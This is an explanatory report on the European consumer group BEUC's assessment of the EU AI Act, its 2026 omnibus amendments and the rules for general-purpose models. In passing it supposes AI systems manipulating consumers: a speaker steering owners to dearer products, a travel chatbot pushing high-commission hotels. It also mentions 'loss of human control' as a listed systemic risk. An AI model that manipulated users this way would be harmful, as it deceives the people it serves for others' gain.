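# The European Consumer Organisation's verdict on the EU AI Act adopted by Parliament in March 2024

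## What BEUC said, and the law it was judging

The European Consumer Organisation, known by its French initials, BEUC, is the Brussels-based federation of Europe's national consumer groups. BEUC thought the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gave consumers some welcome protections but should have gone further. It welcomed the Act on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament adopted it. It had made its detailed criticisms on 9 December 2023, when it called the political deal behind the law "underwhelming".

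### The organisation and the law

BEUC stands for Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. It has more than 40 national consumer groups as members and says it represents consumers in 31 European countries. Much of its work is lobbying. It is listed in the European Commission's register of interest representatives and publishes position papers on draft laws. It also files complaints against companies, including a coordinated set against Meta, which had asked Facebook and Instagram users either to pay or to consent to the use of their data. The Commission and national consumer authorities took action on those complaints. BEUC receives some of its funding from the EU but still criticises EU laws, including this one.

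The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. Food Ingredients First's *EU Parliament approves AI Act* (2024), written for the food trade, lists the four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk.

The Act bans uses in the top tier, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse for a low score. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet a list of requirements before a company can put them on the market. EUbusiness' *EU Parliament adopts landmark AI law* (2024) mentions risk assessment, logs of use, accuracy, transparency and human oversight. In the limited-risk tier, companies mainly have to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and label deepfakes. The Act adds almost no requirements for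 minimal-risk systems, which include most everyday software.

A system's risk tier depends mainly on how it is used. Software that infers feelings from a face is illegal in workplaces and schools, but a company may use it on its customers under certain conditions.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit this scheme badly because one model can end up in a toy, a search engine and a bank's help desk. Negotiators therefore gave them separate rules. Their makers must respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic" (large-scale) risks, its maker must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report incidents.

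Most of what consumers buy falls into the two lower tiers, and much of BEUC's complaint concerns those tiers. Food Ingredients First quotes Julia Buech, an analyst at Rabobank's research arm, who expected the consequences for food manufacturers to be fairly limited because most of the AI they use is low-risk. Buech offered this as reassurance, but for consumers it means that many products escape the Act's stricter duties.

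### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The two then negotiated a common text in meetings known as trilogues. They reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a final round that lasted more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament's two lead committees approved the agreed text on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as Kroet reported in *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2024).

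The law's substance was already settled by then. The text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted that day replaced Parliament's June 2023 amendments with the compromise from the trilogues. BEUC had preferred the earlier version on most points, so it already regarded the text as second best when Parliament approved it in March.

The remaining steps, a check by lawyer-linguists and the Council's endorsement, were formal. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to the citation in *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly chapter. It entered into force twenty days later. Lawmakers planned for the bans to apply six months after it entered into force, the rules for general-purpose models after 12 months, most of the rest after 24 and some high-risk duties after 36. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the AI omnibus, which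 delays some duties and narrows others. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) says the changes bring "significant setbacks" for consumers.

### Two statements, three months apart

Ursula Pachl, then BEUC's Deputy Director General, spoke for the organisation in both December 2023 and March 2024. The December statement is available in full as BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). BEUC's own release of 13 March 2024 could not be found, so Pachl's words from that day come from two news reports. EUbusiness quotes her favourable remarks, and Kroet quotes her criticism and requests.

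| | 9 December 2023, on the deal | 13 March 2024, on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Praised** | The ban on social scoring; the right to complain to a public authority; group court action after mass harm; high-risk status for AI in insurance | The principle that a technology as powerful as AI "needs guardrails"; the ban on social scoring; group court action |
| **Criticised** | Emotion recognition stays legal; AI toys and virtual assistants go "basically unregulated"; the models behind ChatGPT face no independent audit and too little transparency; too much rests on companies' goodwill | The law "should have gone further to protect consumers" |
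| **Asked for** | Proper enforcement; use of product safety law, data protection law (the GDPR) and consumer law as a further safety net | Implementation "without delay"; enough resources for the regulators |

BEUC's December and March verdicts are closer than their tone suggests. Pachl said in December that the Act "should have done more to protect consumers", and used almost the same words in March. Both items that Pachl singled out in March, social scoring and group court action, were already on the list of good points in December. Pachl also spoke of guardrails both times, complaining in December that systems like ChatGPT and Google's Bard would not get the ones they needed for consumers to trust them, but praising the EU in March for recognising that AI needs guardrails at all.

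BEUC's request did change. Its December statement came one day after the deal and almost seven weeks before the final compromise text appeared, which HFW's *European Parliament approves landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* dates to 26 January 2024. BEUC was then reacting to the outline of an agreement, and it already wanted older laws to fill the gaps. Three months later, it could no longer win changes to the text, and Pachl said the "top priority" was for the Commission and governments to implement the law and fund the staff who would enforce it. This looks like an ordinary change of tactics by a lobby once drafting is over, and it gives no sign that BEUC's opinion of the law had improved.

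Pachl does not mention toys, emotion recognition or audits of models in either news report, so they are missing from the March column. Both reports printed only extracts, so the omission does not show that BEUC had dropped those objections, but nobody can cite the March statement as evidence for them either.

Some coverage has mixed BEUC's December criticism with its response to the March vote. The day after the vote, Food Ingredients First reported that BEUC found the result "underwhelming" and quoted Pachl at length on under-regulated products and companies' goodwill, in passages that match the December release almost word for word. A reader of that article would think BEUC responded to the vote with a detailed attack, but BEUC's known remarks from that day contain one general criticism among several compliments. The detailed criticism from December is still relevant to the adopted law,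 because Parliament voted on the text that came out of that month's deal.

### What BEUC had asked for

BEUC called the Act "underwhelming" by standards it had been setting out since 2021. Its first response to the Commission's draft was *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection*. The draft contained no rights for consumers, such as a right to contest an automated decision, and no remedies when something went wrong. BEUC wanted a complaints procedure and collective redress, in which a consumer organisation or similar body goes to court for many harmed people at once. It objected that companies would largely assess their own compliance. It also objected that one part of the draft covered only physical and psychological harm, leaving out financial loss and economic discrimination, the harms that consumer groups deal with most.

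BEUC followed with a position paper, *Regulating AI to protect the consumer*, on 7 October 2021. The paper begins with products already on sale, naming virtual assistants and facial recognition tools, and how they could affect people's autonomy. BEUC still had complaints about virtual assistants two years later.

The following year BEUC condensed its position into a factsheet, BEUC's *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection* (2022), with four demands:

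- some basic duties for all AI systems, and not only for the high-risk ones;
- wider bans;
- rights for consumers, including compensation and collective redress;
- stronger enforcement, with power for the Commission to step in where national authorities failed to act.

BEUC had written most of this before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the list grew afterwards. On 11 May 2023 Parliament's lead committees voted for a tougher version of the Act. In BEUC's *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers*, Pachl called "the explosion of ChatGPT" a sign that the AI age was only beginning. BEUC thought the committees' text was a clear improvement on the Commission's draft and said it dealt with crucial issues that national governments had ignored. But BEUC disliked how the committees would decide which systems count as high-risk, wanted more checks by independent third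 parties, and was unhappy about emotion recognition.

On 25 July 2023, BEUC published recommendations for the trilogues. Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* reports that BEUC favoured Parliament's approach over the Council's on a large majority of points, including the list of high-risk uses. The recommendations also covered generative AI, which produces text or images. BEUC's *AI and Generative AI* (2023), which presented them, raised the question of who should be responsible when an AI system's output harms a consumer.

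By autumn BEUC expected to lose some of this. On 23 October, before a possibly final round of talks, it warned that negotiators could end up with "a weak and unclear approach". Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations* reports that its specific worry was the "unclear and complex" plan for deciding which generative systems had to meet which obligations.

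BEUC's December statement was largely consistent with its earlier positions. It praised the right to complain and collective redress, both of which it had found missing in 2021, so by its own account the law had improved on the first draft. Most of its criticisms were months or years old. Its objections to the committees' text in May had included emotion recognition. Its complaint about companies' goodwill restated its 2021 complaint about self-assessment, and by December it had extended its call for independent checks to the models behind chatbots.

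BEUC had already found fault with the committees' version, so it would probably have been dissatisfied even if Parliament had won every point in the negotiations. By "underwhelming", BEUC meant that the Act fell short of everything it had lobbied for, not that the law left consumers worse off than before. It never suggested that Parliament should vote the deal down.

### How others reacted to the vote

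Industry groups had different worries. Markus Beyrer, Director General of the employers' federation BusinessEurope, approved of the Act's risk-based design and was glad to avoid a patchwork of national laws, but was concerned about legal certainty (BusinessEurope, 2024). Beyrer said the Act leaves so much to later legislation and guidelines that companies could not yet tell how authorities would read it, which they needed to know before investing. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the technology trade body Digital Europe, quoted by Kroet, talked mostly about competition, saying that only 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars) come from the EU and that private investment in AI is about 14 times higher in the United States.

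Beyrer and Pachl agreed that the law's success would depend on its implementation. Beyrer wanted clear rules that companies could follow without excessive bureaucracy, and Pachl wanted regulators to get enough money soon.

Human rights organisations criticised the Act much more harshly than BEUC did, focusing mainly on state uses of AI. In Amnesty International's *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies*, Mher Hakobyan accused lawmakers of putting industry and law enforcement agencies ahead of people's rights. Hakobyan objected that migrants, refugees and asylum seekers would not get equal protection, and that European firms could keep exporting abusive technology. *Reactions to the newly passed EU AI Act*, a round-up from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who criticised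 the exemptions for police and migration authorities and described the bans as "full of loopholes".

Neither BEUC's December release nor the quoted parts of its March statement mention police or borders. BEUC was concerned with companies and their customers, in areas such as children's toys, home speakers and insurance premiums. BEUC and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 both welcomed the ban on social scoring and objected to emotion recognition. ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act passed in Parliament fails to ban harmful biometric technologies* calls for an outright ban on emotion recognition. Their reasons differ somewhat. ARTICLE 19 holds that the technology is irreconcilable with human rights, whereas BEUC called it invasive and inaccurate, so its objection was partly that the product does not work.

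Hakobyan and Pachl differed most on accountability. Hakobyan said the Act lacked proper provisions for it. In both statements, Pachl listed being able to go to court as a group among the law's real gains, as one would expect from an organisation whose members could bring such cases.

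## Which consumer uses of AI are banned, regulated or left alone

BEUC both praises and criticises how the Act sorts uses of AI. Article 5 bans certain uses, and most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 6 and two annexes determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 50 adds transparency duties for certain systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Older laws govern most other uses.

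### Social scoring and manipulation

BEUC welcomed the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). The ban covers AI that rates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

The Commission's 2021 draft applied the ban on social scoring only to public authorities. BEUC objected at the time that companies could score people too, and pointed to an Airbnb patent for software that would rate customers' trustworthiness from social media and other online data. The adopted article covers companies as well. BEUC also wanted the ban to apply wherever the data came from, and even where the bad treatment was proportionate, but lawmakers kept both conditions. A home-rental site that turned away guests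 because of their social media posts would probably break the ban, but it may still give a lower rating to a guest who damaged a previous rental.

BEUC got more of what it wanted on manipulation. It had objected that the draft bans left out financial harm and required an intention to distort someone's behaviour. The adopted Article 5(1)(a) and (b) apply where distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect of a system, and they refer to "significant harm" without limiting it to physical or psychological harm. Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, but it does not list grief or gambling addiction, two of BEUC's examples.

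### Insurance and credit

Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(b) covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except when it is used to detect fraud, and point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Insurance was missing from the 2021 draft, and its addition was a gain for BEUC, which had asked for it.

The Act's high-risk list covers less insurance than Pachl suggested in December 2023, when she said "insurance using AI is considered high-risk". It leaves out motor, home and travel insurance. One of BEUC's examples in 2021 was "price optimisation", in which insurers raise premiums for customers who seem unlikely to switch. A car insurer can use AI for that without taking on any high-risk duties. The list also leaves out debt collection, which BEUC wanted included.

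When a health insurer uses a high-risk AI system, both the system's provider and the insurer have duties. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must meet the general high-risk requirements, such as logging and human oversight, and check its training data for bias (Articles 9 to 15). The insurer, as the deployer, or the company using the system, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case (Article 26). These duties do not limit the premiums an insurer can charge. Providers of insurance and credit systems check their own compliance, although BEUC had wanted outside assessors for every high-risk system.

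### Emotion recognition

BEUC objects that the Act allows emotion recognition to be used on consumers. Article 5(1)(f) bans it only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may therefore use voice analysis to check whether callers sound angry, but not whether its staff sound cheerful.

Emotion recognition software still has to meet some rules when a company uses it on customers. The 2021 draft only required companies to tell people about it. Annex III, point 1(c), now classifies it as high-risk, so from 2 December 2027 a shop that infers shoppers' emotions from their faces will need a system that meets the requirements above and competent staff to oversee it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required the shop to tell people that the system is operating and to process their data lawfully. The AI Act gives shoppers no right to refuse, though data protection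 law may.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so its rules on emotion recognition don't cover software that detects anger in the wording of a chat message. BEUC had spotted a bigger gap in the draft, which counted data as biometric only if it could identify someone. A shop could have avoided the rules by collecting slightly less detailed data. Lawmakers removed the identification requirement.

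BEUC's objection that emotion recognition is inaccurate has had less effect. In a 2021 paper, BEUC quoted psychologists who hold that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl, and asked for a ban on AI without a proven scientific basis. The Act contains no such ban. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the effect of that requirement will depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret the word.

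### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of what it is used for, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision as first published.

Article 6(1) is the product route. It has two conditions, and a system must meet both:

- the AI is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product;
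- that product must undergo a conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements before sale) by an outside body.

Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if its provider decides that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that sorts loan applications by type could qualify, but software that scores the applicants could not, because the exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as someone's finances or health. Most consumer credit scoring and insurance pricing should therefore stay high-risk.

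Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, which is why BEUC and more than 100 other organisations called it a dangerous loophole in October 2023. The Act's main safeguard is that providers must document their reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database.

### A talking toy and a voice assistant

Two examples help test BEUC's claim that AI toys and virtual assistants go "basically unregulated": a doll that chats with a child through a language model, and a kitchen speaker that answers questions and plays music.

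Toy safety law is in Annex I, so the doll can take the product route. Its manufacturer may assess conformity itself if it follows official technical standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment. It was unclear whether a product with the self-assessment option counts as one that "must undergo" outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat it as a product that must, because a manufacturer's choice of procedure cannot change the risk class. A recital in the new Toy Safety Regulation takes the same view. *Manufacturers of toys using AI set to face strict AI Act regime* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that industry considered the recital out of line with the AI Act.

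The remaining question is whether the doll's AI is a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger health or safety. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives a toy's music recommender as an example of AI that meets neither condition. AI that stops a ride-on car before it hits a wall would clearly qualify.

It is less clear whether a chatting doll is high-risk. The Commission's draft counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so a model whose replies might persuade a child to self-harm looks like a component whose failure is dangerous. But the danger must be more than theoretical, and a manufacturer could argue that its filters make the danger only theoretical. The draft has no example of a conversational toy, but by its reasoning an open-ended chatbot for small children is probably high-risk,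 while a doll that picks from recorded phrases is not.

The kitchen speaker falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is also in Annex I, but it meets neither condition. Giving a wrong answer or playing the wrong song endangers nobody, and the directive lets manufacturers assess safety themselves, with or without official standards. The outcome would change if the same AI also controlled combustion in a gas boiler, where a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

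The speaker or the doll could still become high-risk because of how it is used, for example if it performs emotion recognition by inferring a user's mood from their voice.

If neither route applies, a few duties remain. Article 50(1) requires the provider to ensure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks on generated speech. The ban on exploiting a child's age applies to the doll whatever its risk class. Nobody has to test the model for bias, keep logs or provide human oversight. "Basically unregulated" is nearly accurate for the speaker as far as AI-specific rules go, but too strong for the doll.

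### Whether low-risk products need more rules

The European Commission defends this result as proportionate. It says in its draft guidelines that the product route should cover AI that affects safety "while avoiding unnecessary regulatory burdens for low-risk AI enabled products". This argument is convincing for thermostats, fridges and televisions, where most AI is there for comfort or efficiency and a failure means a cold room or a higher bill. BEUC also supports a risk-based law, but wants a minimum set of rules for every system.

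The defence is weaker for assistants, because the Commission's draft excludes purely financial loss from what counts as risk under the product route. A smart speaker that steers its owner towards dearer products, or learns when they are likely to buy on impulse, could cost them a lot of money and still count as low-risk. BEUC worried about this kind of manipulation in 2021. Article 5 prohibits the worst forms, but nobody has to check for them before the speaker goes on sale.

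Defenders can also point out that product safety law already covers toys, but the stronger version is some way off. According to *Tech Watch*, from the product-testing company Eurofins, the new Toy Safety Regulation applies only from 1 August 2030, and toys that meet the old directive can go on sale until then. That directive dates from 2009, long before toys could hold a conversation. EU lawmakers have also weakened this defence in the AI omnibus. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the AI Act deals with risks such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour, and that it complements product laws "without duplicating them".

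But one of BEUC's proposed remedies would not have worked. In 2021 it asked for the Low Voltage Directive, which covers many household electrical devices, to be added to the list of product laws. Manufacturers assess their own products under that directive, so the devices would still have failed the second condition.

### The AI omnibus

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). It would postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. For listed uses, the duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other aids were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. For products, they would start twelve months after that confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest. The proposal would also scrap the database entry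 for providers that exempt themselves under Article 6(3).

BEUC opposed both changes in its 5 February response, *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It argued that the database entry was the only public check on self-exemption and added almost no burden, since providers had to write down their reasons anyway. If there had to be a delay, BEUC wanted it to be short, unconditional and non-renewable.

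Parliament's position of 26 March 2026 kept the database entry and added a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, but it would also have taken many products out of the Act's direct scope and left them to their own product laws. BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) warned that toys, smartwatches and medical devices could all drop out. In April, BEUC's *AI Omnibus*, a two-page brief for the final negotiations, urged lawmakers to reject any change to the Act's scope or to the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

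Negotiators agreed on a deal to simplify the Act on 7 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The Act still covers toys and medical devices. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that in Parliament's debate, the liberal Renew group and several groups to its right thought the simplification too timid, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

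| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
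| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

BEUC said consumers would go without protections they had expected from August 2026. That is right for credit and insurance, where the rules are delayed by 16 months. But the rules for toys were originally due in August 2027, and the omnibus delayed them by one year.

A less visible change, to the exemption for existing systems, may matter more. High-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. According to the omnibus, this exemption covers the whole model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A talking toy launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years. BEUC had opposed extending this grace period.

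### The case for delay

Lawmakers did not keep the August 2026 date, mainly because the technical standards that translate the Act's broad requirements into engineering terms were late and many of the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the date would raise costs by more than it was worth. The law firm William Fry calls this justification "defensible on its own terms" in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*.

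BEUC replied that the companies asking for a pause were mainly responsible for the late standards, because industry does much of the drafting. Its source is a July 2025 joint letter that BEUC itself signed, so the claim needs better evidence. Even if it is true, it does not explain why governments were slow to set up their authorities. BEUC argued more convincingly that people would, in the meantime, continue to face AI decisions about loans and insurance without the promised safeguards.

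BEUC got fixed dates, but they are the same dates the Commission had proposed as final deadlines. This gives companies certainty but removes any chance of an earlier start for consumers.

### What BEUC won and lost

Keeping toys and medical devices in the Act was BEUC's clearest success, and BEUC called it good news in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026). In the same statement, BEUC regretted that machinery, which includes robot lawnmowers, had become "exempt from higher scrutiny". This slightly overstates the change, because the omnibus moves machinery to its own product law but also obliges the Commission to write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into that law by 2 August 2028. Consumers will lose protection only if the Commission does this late or badly.

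Providers that exempt themselves must still register in the database, as BEUC wanted, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds or list the countries where they sell the system. BEUC had asked for detailed entries so that the public could check whether an exemption was legitimate. Authorities can still demand the full reasoning, but Article 6 does not give consumer groups that right.

Lawmakers also changed the classification rules, against BEUC's advice. Under new paragraphs in Article 6, AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Another paragraph excludes products from the high-risk category if they need outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. These changes mostly confirm the reading in the Commission's draft guidelines.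 The kitchen speaker would not have been high-risk anyway, but its maker can now cite the law itself.

BEUC welcomed the deepfake ban as overdue and called it a response to the scandal over Grok, the xAI tool on the social network X that people used to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their explicit consent. A provider breaks it by selling a tool meant to make such images, or one that can foreseeably make them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they set out to make such images. In April BEUC had worried that a careless ban might hit open-source models, and the final text partly addresses that concern by taking into account how a provider releases its system.

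BEUC's largest remaining worry is the new Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 where to limit the high-risk duties for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. It may limit them only where the product's own law gives equal or better protection, and only if overall protection does not fall. BEUC fears "further deregulation", and the risk depends on how generously the Commission judges whether protection is equal. The regulation provides for delegated acts, so Parliament or the Council will have three months to block each one. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the adoption, instead refers to "implementing acts", which Parliament could not veto.

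## The rules for general-purpose AI models

In December 2023 BEUC complained that no independent third party would have to audit the models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and that their makers would not have to disclose enough for "public scrutiny". Under the adopted text, BEUC was right on the first point and mostly right on the second. Since then a voluntary code has brought in outside testers for the most powerful models, and the European Commission has gained the power to inspect models itself, but neither measure makes independent audits compulsory.

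### What BEUC wanted in 2023

In July 2023, BEUC recommended "a set of specific rules" for generative AI in every use, not only high-risk ones, Agence Europe reported. Companies using these systems would have to monitor the effects on consumers for as long as the systems were in service. They would also have to publish their risk assessments, along with a shorter, less technical version telling consumers which risks remained. If a company identified a risk in its assessment, it could sell the system only if it could mitigate that risk.

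In October, according to Agence Europe, BEUC also feared that the negotiators' plan would adequately regulate only generative AI from very large companies and apply weaker rules to many other systems.

### What every model provider must do

Article 53 covers any general-purpose model on the EU market, however customers use it, so BEUC did get rules that apply outside high-risk uses. These rules mostly require paperwork. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, give useful information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content.

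The public sees only the summary of the training content, which mainly helps authors and publishers find out whether a company has used their work. A parent could not learn from it whether a model gives teenagers dangerous advice. Article 53 does not oblige a provider to look for such problems or publish what it finds. It also exempts most open-source models from the documentation and information duties.

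### The extra duties for the most powerful models

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users. Providers of systemic-risk models have four duties under Article 55 in addition to those in Article 53.

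| Duty | Which models | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except most open-source models | The AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) and national authorities, on request |
| Information for firms building on the model | All, except most open-source models | Those firms |
| Copyright policy | All | Nobody outside the company, unless the AI Office asks or the provider publishes it |
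| Summary of training content | All | The public |
| Evaluation, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | Systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Systemic risk | The AI Office, when it checks compliance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | Systemic risk | The AI Office, when it checks compliance |

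BEUC was largely right about transparency. The documents with the most information about a model's dangers either stay inside the company or go only to officials.

BEUC's October objection is also fairly sound. The threshold measures computation, not company size, but few small companies could afford that much computation when the Act passed. The experts who drafted the safety part of the later code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the extra duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to keep the class small, for instance by raising the threshold. That would make sense for a regulator with limited staff, but it would also strengthen BEUC's objection. A chatbot with millions of users can already run on a model below the threshold, and nobody has to assess that model's risks unless the Commission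 intervenes.

### One chatbot, from model to customer

Suppose a travel company builds a chatbot that helps people choose and book holidays, using a model from the systemic-risk class.

The model's maker does most of the checking. It tests the model, tries to make it misbehave, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It needs no official approval before selling access. The AI Office can ask for the documentation and run its own tests, but it does not have to do either.

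The travel company receives a description of what the model can and cannot do. Its chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the Act does not require the company to run its own tests. If the chatbot misstates the cancellation terms or keeps recommending the hotel with the highest commission, the company may have broken consumer law, but the AI Act did not require anyone to check for such problems beforehand.

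The customer learns that the assistant is a machine, unless that is obvious. The Act does not require the travel company to name the model, so a customer may not know whose training summary to look up.

### The case against heavier rules

Developers objected that the rules were too burdensome. On the same day in October 2023 that BEUC complained of a weak approach, about fifteen start-up associations wrote to the negotiators, saying that start-ups would be unable to tell whether their AI counted as risky and that the obligations would be too onerous for them. Industry groups made similar complaints about the code of practice after the negotiations ended. In Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve European industry associations call the reporting duties in the code's third draft too cumbersome. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025)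 quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, which thought even the final version "imposes a disproportionate burden".

The cost to small companies is a reasonable objection to BEUC's broadest demand, published risk assessments for every generative system. These would have cost a ten-person start-up far more, relative to its size, than they would have cost OpenAI. But cost is a weak objection to independent audits of the most powerful models, because their makers spend so much on training that an audit would add little to the total.

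A law can require an independent tester for these models without specifying the tests, and it can require new tests when a model changes. The code that followed the Act does both, for the companies that sign it. This flexibility addresses another argument against writing audits into law, which is that they would soon be out of date. Experts still disagree about how best to test these models, and a list of tests drawn up in 2023 would probably have barely covered AI agents that can break into other companies' computers.

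### What the Code of Practice says about outside testers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign that month. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

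The Act itself leaves the choice of tester open: recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Code is stricter. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to systemic-risk models. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions:

- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model;
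- the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one.

The Code's terms for evaluators are good on paper. Evaluators should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as adequate for most tests. The company may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's responses without their permission.

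Under the first exception, the reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, even if no outsider ever tested it. But the new model must not score noticeably higher than the reference model on capability tests, so a company could hardly use the exception for its most advanced release.

Outside evaluation under the Code also falls short of a usual audit, because the evaluators report on what the model can do but the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself. The company must explain that decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the day the model goes on sale, and update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that too.

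Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish only summaries of their safety reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive details. The summaries are the closest equivalent to the plain-language risk assessment that BEUC wanted in July 2023, but signatories do not have to write them for consumers.

BEUC took part in drafting the AI Act's Code of Practice from September 2024. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), BEUC found "significant shortcomings" and concentrated on transparency and the list of systemic risks. It accepted that the Code could not go beyond the Act, but argued that the law "left ample margin" for better consumer protection.

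The list determines what the evaluators look for. In the final Code, every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Harms closer to BEUC's work, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to mental health, appear only as examples to draw on when a company looks for further risks. A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), had objected that under the third draft, outside assessments would cover only the risks that providers themselves identified. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of Parliament who had worked on the Act were alarmed that assessing several risks to fundamental rights had become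 "entirely voluntary".

So even a thorough outside evaluation of the travel company's model might reveal nothing about whether the chatbot treats the company's customers fairly. BEUC implied in 2023 that an independent audit would help consumers trust these systems. The testing that has emerged is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, which also protects consumers, but not from the problems they usually bring to a consumer organisation.

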